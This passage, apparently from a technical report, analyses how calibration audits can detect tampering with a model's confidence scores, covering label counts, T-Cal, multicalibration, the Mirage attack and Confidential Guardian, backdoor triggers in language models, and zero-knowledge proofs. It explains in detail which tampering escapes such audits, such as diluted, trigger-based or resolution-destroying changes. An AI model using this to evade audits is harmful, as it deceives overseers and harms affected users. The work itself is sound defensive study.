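To look for this shift, an auditor can label *n* answers and average the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the confidence. For a calibrated model the average is close to zero, and chance makes it vary with a standard error of about √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor raises the alarm only when the average lies more than 1.645 standard errors from zero in the suspected direction. To cross that line 80% of the time, the true shift must be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Setting *qg* equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

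$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\; a(1-a)}{(qg)^2}$$

With 90% accuracy the numerator is 0.556. The table shows the result when tampering moves confidence by 50 points.

| Share of traffic affected | Shift in the overall gap | Labels needed | Tampered answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | about 220 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 22,000 | 220 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 2.2 million | 2,200 |

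Detecting tampering that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many labels. At a minute per label, 2.2 million labels would take one clinician about 20 years of full-time work.

Even these figures are too low. The number of tampered answers in a sample also varies by chance, which raises the first figure to about 240. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the auditor knows the model's untampered gap exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about twice as many labels. A small change in the mix of questions could also easily move an untampered model's gap by more than 0.05 points, and more labels would not distinguish that shift from tampering. The labelled answers must also come from real traffic, because in a reference set that never contains the trigger, *q* is zero and no number of labels is enough.

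A better statistic can't remove this limit in general. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) measures miscalibration as the smallest average change to the confidence scores that would make them calibrated. It shows that no test on *n* labelled answers can reliably detect every miscalibration of size about 1/√*n*. If the model was calibrated before the tampering, its miscalibration by this measure is at most *qg*, so in the worst case the number of labels needed again grows as 1/(*qg*)². Some tampering is much easier to detect than this worst case.

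### Flattened confidence stands out and inflated confidence does not

The 2.2 million labels in the table include about 2,200 tampered answers. An auditor would need far fewer if the tampered answers were easy to distinguish from the rest, and flattened confidence can make them so. The backdoor that Zeng and colleagues built left the model's confidence in its answers at little more than 17%, a level that an untampered model reports only when it rates all six options about equally likely.

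Suppose an auditor finds ten answers with about 20% confidence. If that confidence were calibrated, about two would be right. But the trigger changed only the confidence, so a model with 90% accuracy still gets about nine right. If each answer had a 20% chance of being right, the probability of at least nine being right would be about 4 in a million.

An auditor who tests every bin separately must allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) works this out for forecasts of numerical quantities such as temperatures. Ten independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.5% for each. Nine out of ten easily meets that stricter threshold. If the trigger affects 0.1% of traffic, the auditor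 would find ten affected answers in about 10,000 labels instead of 2.2 million.

The check works only if the bin is nearly empty before the tampering. If those 10,000 labels also included 100 honest answers at 20% confidence, the bin would hold about 29 right answers where 22 were expected. Chance alone produces a surplus that large about 6% of the time, so the check would not raise an alarm. An attacker can also lower confidence by less. In the medical service, a drop from 90% to 70% is enough to send an answer to the clinician, and getting nine out of ten answers right at 70% confidence is not unusual.

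Attacks on stated confidence rarely move answers into bins that are normally almost empty, where they would be conspicuous. Obadinma and Zhu found that their models seldom stated a confidence below 50%, even under attack.

Inflated confidence is much harder to spot because models often state high confidence even without tampering. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common figures made up between 78% and 92% of the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

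In 10,000 answers from such a model, about 6,840 would carry a confidence of 100%. Suppose an attacker adds ten more, of which only five are right. Accuracy in that group falls from 79.00% to 78.96%, while chance alone moves it by about half a percentage point from one sample to the next. The check therefore can't distinguish the five added errors from the more than 1,400 that the model makes without tampering. If the untampered model were never wrong at 100% confidence, even one added error would reveal the tampering.

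Stated confidence gives a calibration check even less information in smaller models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven open models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the trials.

### Confidence that is calibrated but uninformative

Some tampering leaves calibration perfect. Such tampering held back every answer in the earlier table of ten, but it can also let every answer through. Suppose half the questions that reach the medical service are easy and the model answers 95% of them correctly, while the other half are hard and it answers 65% of them correctly. The untampered model reports 95% confidence in its answers to the easy questions and 65% in its answers to the hard ones. The service sends the easy answers to patients and holds the hard ones for a clinician.

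Now an attacker makes the model report 80% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer. The ECE stays at zero, but every answer meets the service's threshold. Out of 1,000 questions, the service used to send out 500 answers, of which 25 were wrong. It now sends out all 1,000, and 200 are wrong. No test of overall calibration can detect this, however many labels it uses, because a model that always reports its average accuracy is calibrated by definition.

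The model has lost its resolution, which is the extent to which answers with different confidence also differ in accuracy. A standard formula splits the Brier score into three parts. It is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

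Both before and after the attack, the uncertainty was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the miscalibration was zero. Before the attack, each bin's accuracy was 15 points from the average, so the resolution was 0.15² = 0.0225 and the Brier score was 0.16 − 0.0225 = 0.1375. After the attack, there was only one bin and its accuracy equaled the average, so the resolution fell to zero and the Brier score rose to 0.16.

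Another measure that reacts is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

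The table compares the measures on the same easy and hard questions under three kinds of tampering.

| Confidence reported (easy / hard) | ECE | Brier score | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered (95% / 65%) | 0.00 | 0.1375 | 0.0225 | 0.73 |
| Same for all (80% / 80%) | 0.00 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowered by 30 points (65% / 35%) | 0.30 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 | 0.73 |
| Swapped (65% / 95%) | 0.30 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |

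The Brier score rises in all three cases but doesn't show which one has occurred. Lowering every score and swapping the two scores produce the same ECE, Brier score and resolution, although the swap is far worse for patients, who would receive only the answers to hard questions. Only AUROC differs between these two cases. An auditor therefore needs to measure both calibration and ranking.

Dilution also makes a rise in the Brier score harder to detect. If the attacker makes the model report 80% confidence for every answer, an auditor who knows the earlier score needs about 540 labels to detect the rise with the same 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. If the attack affects only a tenth of the traffic, the auditor needs about 47,000.

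If an attacker destroys a model's resolution but keeps its calibration perfect, the spread of the confidence scores must narrow, which the deployer can see without labelling any answers. This is because accuracy equals confidence at every level in a calibrated model, so the resolution equals the variance of the scores. Keeping the old spread by assigning 95% and 65% confidence at random would spoil the calibration, because accuracy would then be 80% at both levels.

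A narrow spread can also arise without tampering. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals from the open Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and mathematical questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Each signal was first adjusted to match accuracy on other questions. Stated confidence then had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence was well calibrated largely because it stayed near the average, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set its adjusted value never exceeded 50%.

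Ordinary recalibration can also leave confidence calibrated but uninformative. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of language models mainly by pulling confidence on all questions towards average accuracy, while AUROC stayed poor. A deployer who finds this pattern should therefore compare it with the same model's earlier records before suspecting an attack.

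### Errors that cancel within a bin

The ECE can also be zero when the model is miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. For example, in a bin from 90% to 100%, half the answers might have a confidence of 91% and be right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 99% and are right 91% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the measured gap is zero, even though the answers at 99% are wrong nine times as often as their confidence implies.

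Narrower bins would reveal this error, but each would contain fewer answers, so its estimate would be noisier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) avoids bins. Its method sorts the answers by confidence, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each one, and multiplies each difference by that of the next answer. Neighbours have almost the same confidence. If the model is calibrated at that level, the differences are due to chance and their products average zero. If it is consistently overconfident or underconfident there, the two differences tend to have the same sign and their product is positive on average. In the example, the errors are +8 points at one level and −8 at the other, and each contributes 0.08² = 0.0064, so they don't cancel.

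The expected value of this measure is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on simulated data and on models that classify product and restaurant reviews, and it came closer to the true calibration error than binning did. The basic version assumes that no two scores are equal. Stated confidence contains many repeated figures, so it needs the extended version they also provide.

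### T-Cal, and why a small sample exaggerates the error

An ECE computed from a limited sample also tends to err in the opposite direction, by being too high. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, the gap will average about 2.4 points. With only ten answers, it will average about 7 points.

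*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated the upward bias in the expected calibration error (ECE), using confidence scores modelled on those of real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so an alarm based on the ECE could flag a model that is well calibrated. In a separate simulation with a 5% false alarm rate, calibration tests needed more than 10,000 labels to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 labels, they reliably detected only errors above 10%.

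These numbers are much less favourable than the 220 labels calculated earlier for a 5-point shift, mainly because the earlier test checked for a single shift in a known direction, while a test based on the ECE checks for any deviation at any confidence level. The narrower test needs fewer labels but misses errors that cancel out.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, designed a test that corrects for the bias. It starts from the squared gap in each bin and subtracts an estimate of how large that squared gap would be by chance. With a single confidence score per answer, the formula is

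$$T = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\Bigl(\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j\in b}(y_j-c_j)\Bigr)^2-\frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{j\in b}(y_j-c_j)^2\right]$$

Here *y_j* is 1 if answer *j* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c_j* is its confidence. For 100 answers at 90% from a calibrated model, both terms average 0.0009, so their difference averages zero. The correction can change which model appears better calibrated. Lee and colleagues constructed a miscalibrated model whose uncorrected measure, averaged over repeated samples of 10,000 predictions, was lower than a calibrated model's.

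To decide how large *T* must be for an alarm, T-Cal simulates a calibrated model. It marks each answer right or wrong at random, using the reported confidence as the chance of being right, then recomputes *T*, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real *T* exceeds 95% of the simulated values, the test raises the alarm. Wide bins are best for detecting a broad gap and narrow bins for a local one, so the adaptive version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins. It applies a stricter threshold to each to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

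Lee and colleagues applied the test to image classifiers before and after several kinds of recalibration. On 8,000 small photographs, one recalibrated version of a classifier failed the test with an ECE of 1.69%, while another passed with a higher ECE of 1.76%. Ranking models by ECE can therefore mislead when the differences are small.

All nine classifiers failed in their original form, although nobody had tampered with them. Language models would probably fail too, since the six that Dai and Wang tested had ECEs between 0.08 and 0.17. A test for perfect calibration would correctly flag almost any of them, but the alarm would not help detect tampering. Lee et al. and Valentin both describe versions of the test that tolerate a small error, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If the auditor accepts a shift of 2 points, tampering that moves confidence by 50 points can affect up to 4%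 of the traffic without exceeding the limit.

#### Why the calibration curve has to be smooth

T-Cal is guaranteed to detect miscalibration only if the calibration curve, which gives the true accuracy at each confidence level, is smooth enough. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can succeed without some such condition.

The idea of the proof is to take a model whose confidence scores have many decimal places and divide the range around 70% into very narrow intervals. The model's accuracy alternates between 80% and 60% from one interval to the next, so every score is off by about 10 points. For any sample size, the intervals can be made so narrow that the sample almost never contains two answers from the same one. The auditor doesn't know which intervals have the higher accuracy, so each answer looks like a draw with a 70% chance of being right, just as it would from a calibrated model.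 In the worst case, a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches such a model no more than 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

Such a curve is close to the attack that reports 80% for everything. Suppose the attacker instead reports 80.01% for easy questions and 79.99% for hard ones. The true ECE rises from zero to 0.15, because the two scores now identify groups with 95% and 65% accuracy. A deployer who reads both scores as "about 80%" would see no difference. Two such values would be easy to test separately, but an attacker could make the pattern undetectable by spreading it over thousands of values.

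Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by defining miscalibration differently. They use the distance from calibration, which is only 0.01 points in this example because that is how far the scores must move to return to 80%. Their test uses a related measure, the smooth calibration error, which weights each answer's error by a function of confidence. Because this function can change only gradually, it can't isolate very narrow ranges of confidence. The test needs no assumption about the calibration curve, but it does not measure the resolution that the attacker has destroyed.

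The number of labels needed also depends on how calibration error is measured. With the smooth measure, detecting an error half as large takes about four times as many labels, as in the dilution formula. Hu and colleagues show that with binned ECE, the same halving takes at least 5.7 times as many. T-Cal's requirement also grows by a factor of 5.7 if the calibration curve has no steep jumps, and by more if the curve is rougher.

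The problem of very narrow confidence ranges hardly arises for stated confidence. The models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible figures, so an auditor can compare confidence with accuracy separately for each common figure.

### Calibration within groups

Another way to catch the attack that reports 80% confidence for everything is to check easy and hard questions separately, if the auditor can tell them apart. Accuracy is 15 points above the reported confidence on easy questions and 15 points below it on hard ones.

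Multicalibration extends this idea to a list of groups, which may overlap, and requires a model to be calibrated at every confidence level within each group. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a language model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, and still be perfectly calibrated overall.

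Checking groups separately also removes much of the dilution when tampering targets one subject. Suppose the medical service answers questions about 200 drugs in equal numbers, and someone has lowered the confidence for one drug from 90% to 40%. That drug accounts for 0.5% of the traffic, so the overall gap changes by 0.25 percentage points. An overall check needs about 89,000 labels to detect that change, according to the dilution formula.

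Now the auditor labels 20 answers for each drug, 4,000 in all. With 200 tests, the significance threshold for each one drops from 5% to 0.025%. If the model's 40% confidence were accurate for the affected drug, about eight of the 20 answers would be right, and the chance of 17 or more would be about 0.005%, well below the threshold. The model's real accuracy is 90%, so it gets at least 17 right 87% of the time, and the auditor then catches the tampering with less than a twentieth of the labels.

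Checking calibration separately for each topic also helps detect inflated confidence. Wrong answers given at 95% confidence barely change the overall figures when they are mixed with thousands of untampered answers. But if a model gives 20 answers about a single drug at 95% confidence and only ten are right, where 19 should be, the error is obvious.

The formal definitions of multicalibration allow larger errors in smaller groups. Detommaso and colleagues divide a fixed tolerance by the group's share of the data to set the limit on its squared error. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit for a drug with 0.5% of the traffic is 2. Squared error can never exceed 1, so the tampered model would pass. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) weights each group's error by its share, so the drug's 50-point gap counts as an error of 0.0025. Because both definitions bring the dilution back,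 an auditor who wants to protect small groups has to judge each one by its own gap.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that building a predictor with an error of at most *ε* in every group takes on the order of 1/*ε*³ labelled examples, compared with 1/*ε*² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.01, that is a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The higher rate applies when the list of groups may grow as the target error shrinks. For a fixed list, the rate stays at 1/*ε*², but the simplest method divides the data into every combination of overlapping groups, and ten yes-or-no groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

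Auditing an existing model differs from building one, but it also requires enough labeled answers wherever the auditor wants to find an error. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) requires a large enough sample in every relevant combination of group and confidence interval. With 200 drugs, ten confidence bins and 20 labels per combination, the auditor would need 40,000 labels, and rare combinations would take a long time to fill. Repeating the check every week adds more chances of a false alarm.

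Detommaso and colleagues ran into the same shortage when they used multicalibration to correct the confidence of language models. They started with an algorithm that finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, shifts the confidence there by the average error, and repeats. Combinations with few answers gave unreliable averages, so the algorithm tended to fit noise. One of their remedies was to pool all the answers at or above a given confidence level, or all those at or below it, so that each average used more data. An auditor could do the same, but errors at different levels could then cancel again.

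Questions to a language model aren't sorted into groups in advance either. Detommaso and colleagues grouped them by clustering questions with similar meaning and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. For the medical service, it would also make sense to group questions by the drug's name and the patient's age group.

An attacker who knows the list can target a group that isn't on it. The questions that contain a backdoor's trigger also form a group, but the auditor doesn't know which feature to group by, and cryptographic methods can make some triggers practically impossible to find. If the triggered questions are spread thinly over all the drugs, each drug's figures barely change, and the dilution formula applies again.

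## An audit experiment that looked for suppressed confidence

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct test of whether a calibration check can catch tampering. The researchers lowered the confidence of five small models on a chosen kind of input, then ran an audit that looked for the change. The models classified images, tabular data and artificial points, and none was a language model.

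The attacker here is the provider itself. Suppose a lender uses a model to assess loan applications and sends applicants to a further review whenever the model is unsure. The lender wants to avoid lending to a certain group, but openly rejecting them could bring a discrimination case, so it makes the model unsure about them. Those applicants then face a convoluted review or demanding extra requirements, and many give up. The regulator sees few rejections, and checking accuracy wouldn't expose the scheme, because the model's predictions about the group are right as often as before. The lender benefits from that accuracy because it still wants to know who would repay.

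### What Mirage does to confidence

Mirage, the attack in the experiment, is further training that changes the model's confidence only in a chosen region, meaning inputs of a certain kind. There the probabilities move close to an even split, with the right answer slightly ahead. If the lead is *ε* and there are *C* possible answers, the model's confidence ends up near

$$c^* = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

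With 20 possible answers, a lead of 0.15 gives the top answer a probability of about 19% if the others are equally likely. With two possible answers, the top answer's probability can't fall below 50%, and a lead of 0.10 puts it at 55%.

Two models used tabular data. One predicted from census records (the Adult data set) whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attack targeted married people in professional jobs. The other predicted whether a borrower would repay a loan (the Credit data set), and the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. Two other models classified images. One sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad classes, and the attack lowered its confidence on willows, which belong to the tree class. The other estimated age from face photographs (UTKFace), and the attack targeted white men. The fifth model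 sorted artificial points into three classes.

Rabanser and colleagues also proved that for simple feed-forward networks, which pass the input through a series of layers, a provider can always alter the confidence within a region of inputs while keeping the outputs exactly the same everywhere else. Mirage is easier to use but less precise.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy, bin by bin

The audit, Confidential Guardian, runs the model on a reference set and sorts the answers into bins of equal width by confidence. In each bin it compares the number of right answers with the sum of the confidence scores, which is the number that should be right. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, gives the rule for passing. For every bin *b*,

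$$\bigl|\,\text{right answers in } b \;-\; \text{sum of confidence in } b\,\bigr| \;\le\; \alpha\, n_b$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in the bin and *α* is the tolerance. Suppose a bin holds 50 answers with an average confidence of 35%, and 45 of them are right. About 17.5 should have been right, so the difference is 27.5. A tolerance of 0.03 allows 1.5, and the model fails.

This is stricter than a limit on the ECE, because one poorly calibrated bin can fail the model even if the average error over all bins is small. It is suited to detecting an attack like Mirage, which pushes the targeted answers into one or two bins where they stand out.

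### What the audit measured

Mirage left accuracy almost unchanged. On Adult it fell from 85.02% to 84.93%, and within the targeted group from 76.32% to 76.25%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 83.98% to 83.92%, but on the willow images it rose from 91.98% to 92.15%. Accuracy changed as little in the other three models.

Calibration got worse in all five. The ECE rose from 0.0109 to 0.0234 on Adult and from 0.0662 to 0.1821 on CIFAR-100. The error was larger in the bin the attack targeted, at 9.2 points on Adult and 58.5 points on CIFAR-100.

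The two bins differ because they contain different proportions of untampered answers. On Adult, the model had about 55% confidence and 76% accuracy on the targeted people, a gap of 21 points. But a model that chooses between two answers also has many untampered borderline cases at 55%, which dilute the gap. On CIFAR-100, the gap for willows was about 73 points, and there was less to dilute it because an untampered model choosing among 20 classes rarely gives its top class only 19%. If the other answers in the bin were calibrated, willows made up about four fifths of it.

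#### A rise that the willows cannot explain

The ECE on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.116, which is too much to come from the willows alone, because they are only 1% of the images. Moving an answer from one bin to another changes each bin's contribution to the ECE by at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of answers. Moving 1% of the answers can therefore change the ECE by at most 0.02.

A more realistic estimate is the targeted share multiplied by the gap between accuracy and the intended confidence. The table compares this estimate with the reported rise.

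| Data set | Targeted share | Accuracy in the region | Intended confidence | Estimated rise in ECE | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4% | 76% | 55% | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| UTKFace | 22.9% | 62% | 22% | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Artificial points | 5.3% | 100% | 43% | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Credit | 2.2% | 94% | 60% | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 92% | 19% | 0.007 | 0.116 |

The estimate is roughly right for Adult and UTKFace, two to three times too low for the next two, and about sixteen times too low for CIFAR-100. Most of the rise for CIFAR-100 must come from the 99% of images the attack did not target.

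Rabanser and colleagues suggest one possible cause in their appendices. When they removed every targeted example from the reference set, the models were still slightly underconfident. They suggest that the attack also lowers confidence on similar inputs just outside the targeted region, because a neural network's output tends to change smoothly. In CIFAR-100, those inputs might be images of other trees. But a slight effect on similar images can hardly explain a rise of about 0.1 over the whole set.

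The extra training may also have disturbed the model's calibration in general, since the provider had calibrated the model before that training and not after it. The cause is unknown, but results from the attack's other settings are evidence against this explanation. The ECE was 0.068 with a lead of 0.8, the mildest setting, and 0.070 with no lead. Both are close to the original 0.066, although both models had also gone through extra training.

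The jump to 0.18 is therefore poor evidence that the overall ECE reveals tampering with 1% of the inputs. An attack that changed only the willows would have raised the overall ECE to about 0.073, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance or an ordinary update. The error in the targeted bin is much better evidence, because the willows alone can account for it.

### A failed audit shows miscalibration, not intent

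Rabanser and colleagues assume that the provider had calibrated the model properly before the attack, so they attribute any later calibration error to Mirage. They acknowledge that a real auditor can't assume this, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. They therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of tampering.

The paper suggests an auditor might tolerate an ECE between 0.01 and 0.03. According to its own figures, at a limit of 0.03 each of the five models would have received the same verdict before and after the attack. The models for CIFAR-100, UTKFace and the artificial points already exceeded 0.03 before the attack, while those for Adult and Credit stayed below it even afterwards. A limit of 0.02 would have caught the attack on Adult and Credit, but the other three models would still have failed before any tampering.

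At a tolerance of 0.03, the bin-by-bin rule catches all five attacks, but it also fails at least three of the five untampered models. Those three have average errors above 0.03, so at least one bin in each must exceed the tolerance. Rabanser and colleagues don't report the targeted bin's error before the attack, a false alarm rate or a detection rate. The experiment therefore shows that Mirage has a visible effect, but not how reliably an auditor could tell it from an ordinary fault.

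Small bins make false alarms even more likely, because the rule ignores the number of answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the bin passes at a tolerance of 0.03 only if exactly seven are right, which happens 27% of the time. The appendices do advise auditors to account for sampling error when choosing the tolerance, and to measure how miscalibrated comparable models usually are.

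### A milder attack

Detection weakened when the attack lowered confidence by less. On CIFAR-100, the intended confidence is about 53% with a lead of 0.5 and 81% with a lead of 0.8. As the lead rose to 0.5 and then 0.8, the error in the targeted bin fell from 58 points to 16 and then 12 on CIFAR-100, and from 9.2 points to 6.3 and then 4.9 on Adult.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a milder attack is also less useful to the provider, because the targeted people's confidence scores are no longer distinct from everyone else's. On UTKFace, for instance, the overlap between the scores of targeted and other faces grew from 0.11 to 0.91, where 1 is complete overlap. This is a problem for a lender that wants to turn away only one group. But a provider doesn't always need a clean separation, because confidence only has to fall just below the threshold.

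On the Adult dataset, a lead of 0.5 gives an intended confidence of 75%, and the model is right about 76% of the time in the targeted group. At that confidence, the group as a whole would be almost perfectly calibrated, but people about whom the model was once 95% sure would fall below an 80% threshold. No calibration test can detect this loss of resolution. In the actual experiment, however, the targeted bin still showed an error of 6.3 points.

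At the opposite extreme, with no lead, the right answer no longer stayed ahead, and accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%. The calibration error nearly disappeared, because a confidence of about 5% is roughly correct for a model that is right 6% of the time. A separate accuracy check on willows would catch this at once, but overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

### Coverage of the reference set

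An audit can find a gap only where the reference set has examples. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by removing more and more of the targeted examples from the reference set. Detection became less reliable on every data set as they did so.

A rough calculation for CIFAR-100 shows how quickly this happens. The test set contains 100 willows, and if they make up four fifths of the targeted bin, the bin also holds about 25 other images. With all the willows present, the error is 58 points. With only five, the bin holds 30 answers and the error falls to about 12 points, while chance alone typically produces an error of about 7 points in a bin that size. An auditor could easily leave such a gap in a reference set by accident, for example by collecting loan applications from a region where few people under 35 apply.

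Checking each group separately also helps here, if the auditor can name the likely targets and the reference set has enough examples of each. The published audit pools all examples into one set of bins. On the Adult dataset, auditing married professionals alone would have shown a gap of about 21 points instead of 9.

A secret trigger, such as the one Zeng and colleagues planted in language models, is the extreme case of poor coverage. The targeted region is every input that contains the trigger, which only the attacker knows, so the auditor can't deliberately collect examples. Any that turn up by chance will be so rare that, by the dilution formula, the auditor would need more labels than it could feasibly collect, unless the altered answers land in a nearly empty bin. The auditor also can't rely on the tampering slightly affecting neighbouring inputs, since Rabanser and colleagues proved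 that in simple networks a provider can leave every output outside the region unchanged.

### What the zero-knowledge proof adds

So far the audit assumes that the auditor can trust the confidence figures. A dishonest provider could invent them, reporting high confidence during the audit and low confidence to the applicants it wants to discourage. Nobody outside could check, because the model is a trade secret. Confidential Guardian addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The procedure has five steps.

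1. The provider commits to the model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the weights, but the provider can't change them afterwards.
2. For each reference example, the provider proves that the committed model really produces a certain set of probabilities. The auditor doesn't see the probabilities.
3. The provider proves which bin each answer belongs in and adds it to that bin's hidden totals: the number of answers, the sum of their confidence and the number that are right.
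4. The two parties check, still on hidden values, that every bin is within the tolerance.
5. The protocol reveals a single result, pass or fail.

The provider can't falsify the figures at any step, and the auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the result. The auditor therefore doesn't learn which bin failed, or whether the model was overconfident or underconfident there, though both facts would help to distinguish Mirage from ordinary overconfidence.

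Proving that the model ran correctly would not be enough without the calibration check, because Mirage puts the low confidence into the weights. A tampered model therefore reports low confidence even when it runs correctly. The calibration check covers only the committed model, so each customer's answer also needs a proof that it came from that model. Otherwise, the provider could switch models after the audit or treat test queries differently.

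Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can pass a cryptographic audit with a model that behaves quite differently on fresh data. They tested audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, not calibration, but a proof of calibration also covers only the examples in the reference set. They propose that the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws the examples. Once the provider has seen those examples, the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. Confidential Guardian can also run on a reference set that the provider supplies, which takes fewer resources, but Rabanser recommends this only where the auditor can trust the provider to choose representative data.

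### The cost, and whether it is practical for language models

On a laptop, the proof took 0.033 seconds per example for the artificial points, 0.42 seconds for Credit and 0.73 seconds for Adult. For the face model, a ResNet-50, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per example. At these rates, the whole Adult reference set of 9,769 people would take about two hours, while the 4,741 faces would take 18 days and require the two parties to exchange about six terabytes of data.

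A ResNet-50 is much smaller than a modern language model, so in 2025 such an audit looked impractical for language models. Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, taking 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds but only spot-checks the computation and gives a weaker guarantee.

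Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved every step of a 32-billion-weight model's computation on 4,096 tokens of text in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the computation for 10,000 reference questions of this length would take about 11 days on one processor and cost about $640, which is affordable for an occasional audit. But a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so few providers would attach one to every answer.

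Sable is meant for open-weight models because it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. Its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On one test, that version's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve this same version to customers, since the original's confidence could differ.

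For closed models, the closest candidate is FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic. As Solberg describes it, FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights and proves about 111 tokens per second on one processor. At that rate, ten thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the reply.

Both systems prove what text a model produced. Whether that is enough for a calibration audit depends on how the audit measures confidence. Stated confidence is part of the text, so a proof of the whole reply covers it. Sampling agreement also requires proof that the provider drew the repeated answers fairly. Sable can prove this because a seed fixed in advance determines the random choices, but FlashProve doesn't check sampling. For token probabilities, the proof would have to cover the probabilities as well as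 the chosen token. The audit would then add the binning step, which is simple arithmetic and takes little computation compared with running the model. The parts for such an audit exist in 2026, at least for open-weight models, but Confidential Guardian has only been tested on small classifiers.

Proving how the provider trained the model would be a more direct safeguard. In 2025 Rabanser and colleagues considered this infeasible except for simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has since reported zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, the proof took 131 seconds on a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a training run. Even a complete proof of training would not expose a provider that followed the agreed procedure on data it had tampered with. Rabanser and colleagues expect tampering with data to be harder to control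 than Mirage and more likely to reduce accuracy.

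## Monitoring calibration over time, and where the correct answers come from

An audit measures a model's calibration on one day. An update, an edited instruction or a new server setting can later change the model's confidence, so a deployer has to keep testing for as long as the service runs. But repeated tests raise false alarms even when nothing has changed, and every test needs fresh answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

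### Why a daily test keeps raising false alarms

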